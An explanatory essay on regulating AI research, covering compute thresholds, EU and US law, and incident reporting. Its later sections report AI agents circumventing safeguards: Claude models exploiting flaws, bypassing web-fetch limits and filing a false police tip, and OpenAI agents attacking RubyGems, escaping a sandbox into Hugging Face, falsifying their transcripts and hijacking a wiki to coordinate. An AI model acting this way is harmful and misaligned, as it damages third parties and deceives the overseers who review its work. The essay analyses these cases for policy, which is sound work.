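# Government regulation of AI research: its scope, its instruments, and the case for starting with military uses

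## What governments could regulate, and with what tools

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to limit the harm it can do, from unfair hiring software to cyberattacks and weapons that choose their own targets. Most current law applies to AI products and how people use them. A smaller and more disputed set of laws and proposals covers the building of the most capable systems and the research that makes them possible. Many supporters of such rules have argued that the first binding ones should cover military uses, especially autonomous weapons.

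Research here means finding new methods for building more capable or safer AI. Development means using those methods to make a particular model, and deployment means putting the model to use. A law can apply at any of these stages, and the choice matters because each stage involves different people, who leave different evidence of their work.

### From the chip to the customer

Training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, takes thousands of specialised processors running together for weeks or months. A government can control who buys those chips, which countries they go to, and who may rent time on them. California's legislature tried to regulate rentals in 2024 with S.B. 1047, which would have required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center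 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Researchers try out ideas on small models before any large training run. Such an experiment may need a handful of chips and a few days, and it leaves very little for an inspector to find. A government could still attach conditions to research grants, or require a review board to approve projects in advance. Existing law mostly does not regulate this work. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts research, development and prototyping before a system reaches the market, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains.

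That exemption is narrower than it sounds, because some duties already apply during the next step, the large training run that gives a model its general abilities. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) counts a model's life from the start of this run. A company that means to put one of the biggest models on the market must therefore assess risks and guard against theft well before release. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's size threshold, which can happen while the model is still in training.

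Next the company's staff use the model, sometimes for months before anyone outside sees it. A government could demand safety tests or stronger security before that point. Researchers may also publish how they built the model, as a paper or as code, and they cannot withdraw a method once rivals have read it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes one treaty proposal that included oversight of scientific publications for this reason. US export law can also apply to sharing methods, because it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export.

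A company can release a model to the public in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the service. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but it then can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. A government can require tests before either kind of release, or treat the two differently. The AI Act combines these approaches to some extent. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they are in the class it treats as posing systemic risk.

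Finally, governments can regulate the uses of AI, such as screening loan applicants, reading medical scans and picking military targets. They have the most experience here, since they already regulate lending, medicine and war. The AI Act covers civilian uses in detail but exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Among military uses, autonomous weapons draw the most attention. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already binds anyone who uses them. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks that would disproportionately harm civilians. States have been discussing whether autonomous weapons need their own rules since 2014, most recently in November 2026.

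In practice, the same work can be research, development and deployment at once. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public in 2023 (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Suppose that during such a period, staff used a new model to write code and plan experiments for its successor, as AI companies now routinely do. The company would be deploying the model, since people would be relying on its output. It would also be developing the successor and, if an experiment turned up a better training method, doing research.

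The overlap between research and internal use has legal consequences. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act has no such clause, and Pistillo, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds arguments for and against applying it to internal use. The Act covers systems that a provider supplies "for own use", but exempts those built and used for the sole purpose of scientific research. On Pistillo's reading, the Act covers a system used internally unless the system fits the research exemption exactly. A model built only to assist researchers might therefore be exempt, but a general-purpose model that the legal department also uses would not be.

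### The tools

Most regulation at these stages relies on seven tools, which differ in how much they leave to the developer's choice. Liability leaves the most. The developer may build and sell what it likes, but a court makes it pay damages if the product injures someone and the law holds the developer responsible. Liability deters harm through the prospect of paying damages, so it is less effective against harms too large for any company to pay for.

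A reporting duty requires a developer to tell a government or the public about a model, a test result or an incident, but the developer does not need permission to proceed. According to CSIS, developers usually have 15 days to report an incident under S.B. 53, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

Registration is slightly more demanding. The developer must add itself or its model to an official list, often before some activity begins, so that officials know whom to watch. Under a pure registration system, officials cannot reject a complete entry.

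In an audit, an outsider examines the model or the company's safety procedures and checks them against a standard or the company's own promises. Illinois made outside evaluation mandatory in S.B. 315. California dropped that requirement from S.B. 53 before passage and asks developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or giving them to foreign nationals, without government permission. Developers can still develop them and sell them to fellow citizens.

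Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal until the government permits it, and officials can refuse or set conditions. New medicines reach the market this way. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, though the idea has since lost support in the United States.

A prohibition makes an activity illegal, with no way to get permission. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The ninth ban takes effect in December 2026 and covers systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a far broader ban, on creating any AI that exceeds human abilities at most tasks.

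Statutes usually combine several of these tools. A tool's name is a poor guide to how strict it is, since a licence that officials always grant restricts a company less than an audit it can fail.

### Measuring a training run

Lawmakers who want to regulate only frontier models need a way to identify them. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. People often confuse this count with operations per second, which is a measure of speed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

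For language models there is a rule of thumb, which the European Commission also uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, on which the developer trains it. The 6 comes from the two halves of training. For every token, the computer first runs the text forward through the model to produce a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. (The rule assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those only the active ones count.)

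Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the figures that Meta published in 2024 for the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, set the threshold at 10²⁶ and add a test of the developer's revenue, $500 million a year. The model in the example used nearly four times the European threshold but only a little over a third of the American one. It would therefore carry the heaviest set of duties under the AI Act and fall outside both state laws.

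A second way to calculate the number of operations is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. A worked example in the European Commission's guidelines uses Nvidia's H100 chip, running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 chips about 89 days.

Regulators partly decide what counts toward the total. The Commission allows developers an error of up to 30 percent. They must count the computation used to generate private training data, including data they later discarded, but not safety testing or exploratory projects whose only benefit is what the researchers learned. So a company could use a lot of computation to find better methods, which is research in the strict sense, without adding to the total that triggers the law. How well such thresholds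 identify dangerous models is contested.

### The debate of 2010 to 2015

None of these tools existed when people first argued about regulating AI research. They were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed humans across a wide range of tasks. Most academics at the time thought AGI seemed remote.

John McGinnis, a legal scholar, argued in 2010 that governments should fund research into safe AGI rather than try to regulate AGI development. *Regulation and AI Risk*, an entry on the LessWrong forum's wiki by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, summarizes two of his reasons. First, rules would have to be global to succeed, and nations might well race each other. Second, nuclear weapons need a large infrastructure, but someone could do AGI research in a garage. Kaushal and Nolan added in 2015 that any project willing to dodge the rules would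 move faster than those that obeyed them.

In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed boards to oversee AGI projects, similar to the ones universities already have for medical and social research. The AGI boards' powers would range from supervision to outright bans. In 2015, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer made probably the most useful practical argument for regulation. He argued that governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in AI research and development, and that the law can regulate such organizations.

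Scherer has turned out to be right about frontier models. Training one can take ten thousand chips running for three months, and that many chips will not fit in a garage. McGinnis's point still holds for small experiments, which need little equipment, and the problem of rival nations remains.

Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the range of proposed responses and placed regulation among the five they found most promising for the medium term, along with ideas such as confining an AGI or building one that only answers questions. They did not expect regulation soon, and they thought rules for AI applications would probably not extend to basic research. The AI Act has so far fit that forecast, since it sets detailed rules for uses of AI and exempts research.

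The early advocates mostly did not explain how their proposals would work. Several were "vague on the details", as Kaj_Sotala and colleagues put it. A call for a review board, for example, leaves open who would sit on it, which projects it would review, and what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it or moved abroad. The following sections address these details for each proposal.

### The position in December 2026

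The United States, the European Union and China have no general rules for AI research itself. The United States also has no federal statute on frontier models. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025 and ordered agencies that December to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026 he set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to new models. That same month, according to CSIS, his administration used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Binding safety duties for frontier developers come from the states, through S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres.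 The EU has the broadest law and has begun to enforce it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. But the EU has postponed its rules for many high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, the National Law Review reports. China regulates AI mainly at release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services able to sway opinion, and they do not apply to models that a developer keeps from the public.

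## The case for leaving research free and regulating uses

Many opponents of new rules for AI developers accept that governments should regulate what people do with AI, but want them to leave the research alone. In the United States, the most active advocates of this view are the technology industry's trade associations and free-market research institutes such as the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute.

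### The argument

On this view, a method harms nobody until somebody uses it. The same improvement in training may end up in software that analyzes medical scans and in software that writes scam emails, and a regulator looking at the research cannot tell how it will be used. But the scam is already a crime, whether a person or a program wrote the email. Doctors are liable for negligent treatment even if they relied on software, and manufacturers are liable for defective products. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, argues that cyber theft needs no new law because it is already illegal, and would rather give police and existing agencies the resources to adapt.

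Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, written for Cato, turns this into something like a procedure for lawmakers. They should first check whether existing rules cover a concern. If there is a gap, they should fill it with a narrow rule for the specific application, and otherwise leave people free to use the technology. Her main reason is that nobody knows where AI is going, any more than lawmakers in 1996 knew where the internet was going. The United States took a similar approach to the internet, and she credits that choice with part of its companies' later success. (Only part, which is sensible. American companies also had plenty of capital and a large home market, and one country's history cannot separate these causes.)

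Cato gives the newly elected Congress similar advice. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) observes that members want heavy regulation, but the administration prefers a light touch and can veto any bill. He sees an opening for a modest law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Part of his case is about what can pass now, and it would lapse under a different president. His more lasting argument, made in an op-ed in the *Washington Examiner*, is that rigid rules could stifle the technology before anyone fully understands its benefits.

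Supporters of this approach also argue that research is hard to separate from development and deployment, and that a broadly written law would cover even a graduate student with a few rented chips. But a law that exempts research has to define it too. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* finds a similar fault in a House draft bill that sorts companies into developers and deployers, when the same company is often both. The difficulty of drawing these distinctions counts against any law that depends on them, including one that exempts research and regulates uses.

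Supporters also argue that rules on research push work abroad, as McGinnis feared in 2010, and favour large companies, which can spread legal costs over more revenue. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) points to the economic stakes, citing a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032. It also objects on free speech grounds, and US courts might well strike down some limits on research for that reason.

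The argument is weakest where it assumes that making a harmful use illegal is enough to deal with it. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The break-ins were already illegal, but criminal law does much less to deter someone who can download a capable model and work from another country than someone who expects the police to find them.

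### Reforming institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also doubt that slowing AI development is the main way to keep society safe, but for different reasons, and they want far more change in public institutions than Cato does. Their essay announces STABL, a non-profit research organisation, and builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

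They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, keeping models away from people who would misuse them can only be one defence among several. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. For the South Korean banks, that would presumably mean catching intruders sooner and restoring service faster, whatever tool the attacker used.

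When a new risk appears, Cato first asks whether existing rules already cover it. Kapoor and colleagues value existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. Huddleston would probably like faster drug approval too, and the two camps share some complaints. For instance, Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. But their case does not rest on economic freedom or a general preference for less government.

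The case for leaving research free depends a lot on whether AI comes to automate AI research. A company could then gain a dangerous capability quickly and internally, leaving everyone else little time to become resilient. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing for this possibility. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Such results go out of date fast, so they plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

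### The exclusions in EU law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making the use-based principle binding law. Article 2 lists the Act's exclusions, and two of its paragraphs deal with research.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If a university builds a model to predict protein shapes and uses it only for research, the Act never applies to it.

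Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a system or model goes on the market or into service, whatever its eventual purpose. A company can therefore experiment with hiring software without meeting the Act's requirements, but must meet them when it starts selling the software. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. To test most high-risk systems this way before release, a company must get a regulator to approve its plan and, with some exceptions, get informed consent from the people involved.

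These exclusions leave much uncovered. The Act does not stop a laboratory from looking for a dangerous method or publishing one. The exception for real-world testing suits a planned product trial, such as hiring software that a few employers try out on real applicants, but is a poor fit for a laboratory test that reaches the outside world by accident. The duties that begin with the main training run apply only to companies that intend to market the model, so a developer that trained a very large model and kept it purely for research could make a good case that both exclusions apply to the model.

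The gaps are smaller than they look because other law still applies. Article 2(8) requires research to comply with the rest of EU law, so the privacy regulator can still act against a laboratory that mishandles personal data.

### Compliance costs and displacement

The most detailed public estimates of what AI rules cost a company come from Renda and colleagues (2021), whose *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* was published when the AI Act was still a proposal. They based their estimates largely on the cost of the staff time each duty would take. The biggest item was a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that the Act requires from companies selling high-risk AI. They estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

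A cost like that is a heavier burden for small firms. The upper figure is 3.3 percent of a year's revenue for a company with €10 million in sales, and 0.033 percent for one with €1 billion. The larger company would probably need a more elaborate system, but hardly one a hundred times as expensive. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) put the total for a €10 million company with one high-risk system at up to €400,000, enough to cut its profit by 40 percent. His publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, is a think tank that generally opposes such rules. Researchers who had worked on the original study objected that his figure assumed a company with no quality system, when many already have one.

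All of these are forecasts, and they concern rules on uses. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit, which the use-based camp would regulate instead of research. Colorado's AI law also regulates uses, since it covers consequential decisions about people. Adam Thierer testified at the 2025 congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that the state's lawmakers delayed it because of its costs and confusing provisions. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt smaller developers from their heaviest duties. The argument about small firms is therefore stronger against broad rules on uses than against the frontier laws already enacted. It might also apply to a licensing system for research, but nobody has run one, so there are no costs to measure.

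There is less evidence that rules push work abroad. Huddleston points out that companies could not launch various AI products in Europe early on because of concerns about its privacy law. These delays disadvantaged Europeans, but they do not show that any laboratory moved.

The House committees' joint report of November 2026 has much more detail on how American companies came to use Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months the committees collected documents and written answers from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also read internal evaluation records, received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics.

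Airbnb told US lawmakers that an assistant running on a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A second model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything because the models are free to download, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use them.

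The committees did not test whether regulation drives AI work to China, and their findings mostly suggest other causes for the adoption of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes that adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best American models. The committee also describes Chinese state funds, subsidised computing and developers who copied capabilities from American models through fraudulent accounts. American companies had no federal law on frontier models to avoid, and China's rules on releasing AI services are stricter.

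Showing that a rule displaced research would require comparing similar companies with and without the rule, or the same companies before and after it, and counting where the researchers and training runs went. Three companies that all use Chinese models don't provide that comparison, but they do support the narrower claim that customers now have alternatives to American models. If a future American law made domestic models more expensive or stopped companies from publishing their weights, DoorDash could turn to any of the six or more Chinese developers whose models it has already downloaded or evaluated.

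The chairmen's own remedies partly restrict uses. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, while building up American open-weight models as an alternative.

### Harm before release

The main objection to regulating only uses is that AI can do harm while it is still inside the company that made it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives recent examples involving its Claude models. In different cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past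 limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

One of the forms Claude submitted during Anthropic's internal tests was an invented tip to the police, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip in July to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, as Fortune (2026) reports in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic called the real-world impact of the incidents minimal, and briefed the White House and the agencies involved. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

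Haiku 4.5 was already on sale by then, so "harm before release" doesn't quite describe that case. But no customer was involved, so a law that applies only when a company sells a model or a customer uses it would not cover the incident.

Defenders of the use-based view can reasonably reply that sending an AI agent onto the open web is a use of it, no matter who sends it, and that negligence law applies whether or not the model is for sale. A carmaker that tests a prototype on a public road has to pay for a fence it carelessly knocks down, even if it never sells the car. So ordinary liability can cover these cases without a special law on AI research.

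In principle that is right, but few of the October cases would support a lawsuit. Negligence requires actual damage, and a false tip marked as spam takes up only a few minutes of police time. At least in California, unwanted contact with someone's computer must damage the computer or impair its working to support a claim, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). The main federal law on computer crime requires intentional access, which is hard to prove when the company did not intend what its model did. Private suits under it usually need a loss of at least $5,000. Strict product liability, which does not require victims to prove carelessness, generally applies only to products that a company has sold or distributed. A victim of an internal test would have to prove negligence, mostly from records that the developer holds.

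Small liability for small harms seems about right for these incidents, and Anthropic changed its practice without a court order. But a more capable model that behaved the same way could do serious damage, and under liability a company pays nothing for a near miss. Liability also deters less when the damage would exceed what the company can pay, so it works best when the damage is large enough to sue over but small enough for the company to pay.

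The light-touch position also has an internal tension, because most American liability law is state law, and many of the people who want to rely on it also want Congress to override state AI laws. Just Security reports that the White House asked for this in March 2026. A federal law could make an exception for "generally applicable" laws, which would presumably include negligence. But LawAI, in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found no cases that do much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI, and expects different courts to reach different conclusions. Companies could spend years arguing about whether existing liability law still applied to them.

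Victims also cannot sue over an intrusion that neither side has noticed. Anthropic did not discover until August 2026 that an early version of one of its models had gained access to an outside system in January, one of four more serious incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes.

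## The case for disclosure and incident reporting

Courts and regulators can't respond to an intrusion that nobody has told them about. Many people who disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI therefore agree that a first step is to make developers report what they build, how they test it and what goes wrong.

### What governments don't know

To set good safety rules, such as which tests a model must pass or how well its weights (the trained parameters) must be secured, officials need to know what current models can do and how they fail. A handful of companies hold most of that knowledge. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that European authorities had very little insight into Anthropic's Mythos model after the company limited it to selected partners in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute was the exception, because it could test the model directly.

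The fullest version of the argument comes from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed S.B. 1047. They find the AI industry opaque about its data, its safety practices, its testing and the effects of its models after release. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information, outside evaluators check it with some legal protection, and a reporting system collects the harms that appear once people use the models. Agencies could often act on those reports under their existing powers, and lawmakers would learn of any harms that no agency had the power to address.

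This makes disclosure acceptable to many people who would otherwise leave research unregulated. Bommasani also co-wrote the essay on resilience with Kapoor and Narayanan. Huddleston wants lawmakers to ask first whether existing rules cover a concern, but they can't easily tell without knowing what has gone wrong. Disclosure would also support ordinary liability, because anyone who sues over an internal test needs the developer's records.

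It is also what legislatures have been willing to pass. Of the state bills that CSIS compared, the strictest failed, and those that became law mostly mirror what leading companies already do. (That helps to explain why the companies tolerate these laws. It also suggests that officials may not learn much from them that a company was unwilling to tell them anyway.)

### Who must report what

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require reports to the Department of Commerce from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location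 and computing power. The order did not require anyone to report accidents. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to collect the information every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission when a model will cross the size threshold and, under Article 55, to report "serious incidents" involving its largest models to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, but a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories must then send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident,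 and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

In California, S.B. 53 requires any developer of a frontier model to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must send the Office a summary, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

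| | Reports go to | Deadline for incidents | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Department of Commerce | No duty to report incidents | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
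| S.B. 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 2027 |

### The RubyGems incident

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share packages of code written in Ruby. On 11 May 2026 automated accounts began flooding it with malicious packages. Ruby Central, which runs the registry, stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). SecurityWeek reported at the time that existing packages were intact and that the attackers did not appear to be targeting ordinary users.

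The public learned who was responsible four months later, from a non-profit group rather than the company. On 11 September the group, the Nightingale Collective, traced the packages to agents run by OpenAI. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) sets out the evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as another swarm of OpenAI agents, which had taken over a little-used German wiki and used it as a message board.

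The RubyGems agents mostly collected public information from British local government websites. To get it, they ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site. The Collective says they also tried to use an unfixed security flaw to steal users' API keys, the credentials that let a program act for its owner. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but described their tasks as benign. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

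Did OpenAI have to report any of this? Order 14110 was long gone, and it covered training plans and test results anyway.

S.B. 53 was in force, but it recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, and each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody was injured at RubyGems, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agents deceived OpenAI. So California almost certainly did not require a report.

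The RAISE Act had not taken effect. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more promising, because it counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought its wording close to California's.

The answer under EU law is less clear. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as hiring software, and never adapted it to general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property here seems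 to mean physical objects. On that reading, a four-day pause in registrations, with some malicious files to clean up, is not a serious incident.

But the Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model" and give cyberattacks as an example. LawAI argues that this includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. If so, RubyGems may well count, since the agents ran unauthorised code on someone else's servers. Still, nobody has settled how bad a breach must be to be "serious", and the guidelines do not bind courts. The Act also might not apply if the agents ran only on models that OpenAI never put on the EU market.

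A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems. It is unclear when the company knew about the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possibilities. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after similar incidents had come to light, or it found the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. The remedy depends on which is true. A clearer definition would help if OpenAI knew and chose not to disclose, but if it had not found the attack, it would have needed to search more thoroughly before it had anything to report.

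OpenAI did report a worse incident, in which its agents escaped an isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 700 agents took part, and some falsified the transcripts of their activity. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that even this incident fell short of the state's reporting threshold. The falsified transcripts seem fairly close to the deception that S.B. 53 describes, but the developer must still judge whether they show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and it has little reason to decide that they do.

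Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the EU. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes a Commission spokesperson, who would not say when the report arrived. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the case. Reuters' account seems more reliable because it quotes a named official. OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the incident, since a message board full of agents is not clearly a security breach or a serious harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes.

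### Changing the definition

Newsom has ordered California's agencies to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI proposes that developers report certain events even if no one is harmed. These would include an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model getting around its developer's controls, and unauthorised access to unreleased weights. Developers would also report near misses that they consider important for public safety. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold.

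The RubyGems incident would probably count as an autonomous cyberattack under that definition, and the size of the model would no longer matter. It is also much easier for an official to check whether a model broke into a server than whether a developer misjudged the risk of catastrophe. But if agents often work around small restrictions during training, a broad definition could bury the serious reports among hundreds of trivial ones, and California would need people able to sort them.

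A federal law could overtake this work. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks explaining how they protect their model weights, respond to critical safety incidents and manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Trahan's office says the bill would also create federal standards for outside audits, which state attorneys general could enforce.

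In exchange, the draft would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not state laws on use or deployment. Trahan's office says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the bill does not distinguish this from overriding them. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

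His objection is especially strong for incident reporting. The sponsors released their draft before the Hugging Face attack and before anyone had linked RubyGems to OpenAI. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as California's, 50 people or $1 billion. If Congress also copied California's definition of an incident, the states could not fix it for three years. But a good federal definition would cover developers nationwide, and filing one report would be less work for them than filing three.

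### Outside auditors

Reporting laws rely on the company to notice an incident and describe it accurately. An auditor can check that description by reading logs, repeating tests and interviewing staff. An audit is of little use unless the auditor has access to those records, has a standard to measure against, and can report problems without losing the contract.

Illinois requires outside audits, but New York's legislators removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. At the federal level, there is so far only a promise of audits.

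Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House in September 2026. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as intended), give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, accept outside evaluation, and let an independent committee of the board review progress. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement, so a company that breaks the agreement faces no penalty under it.

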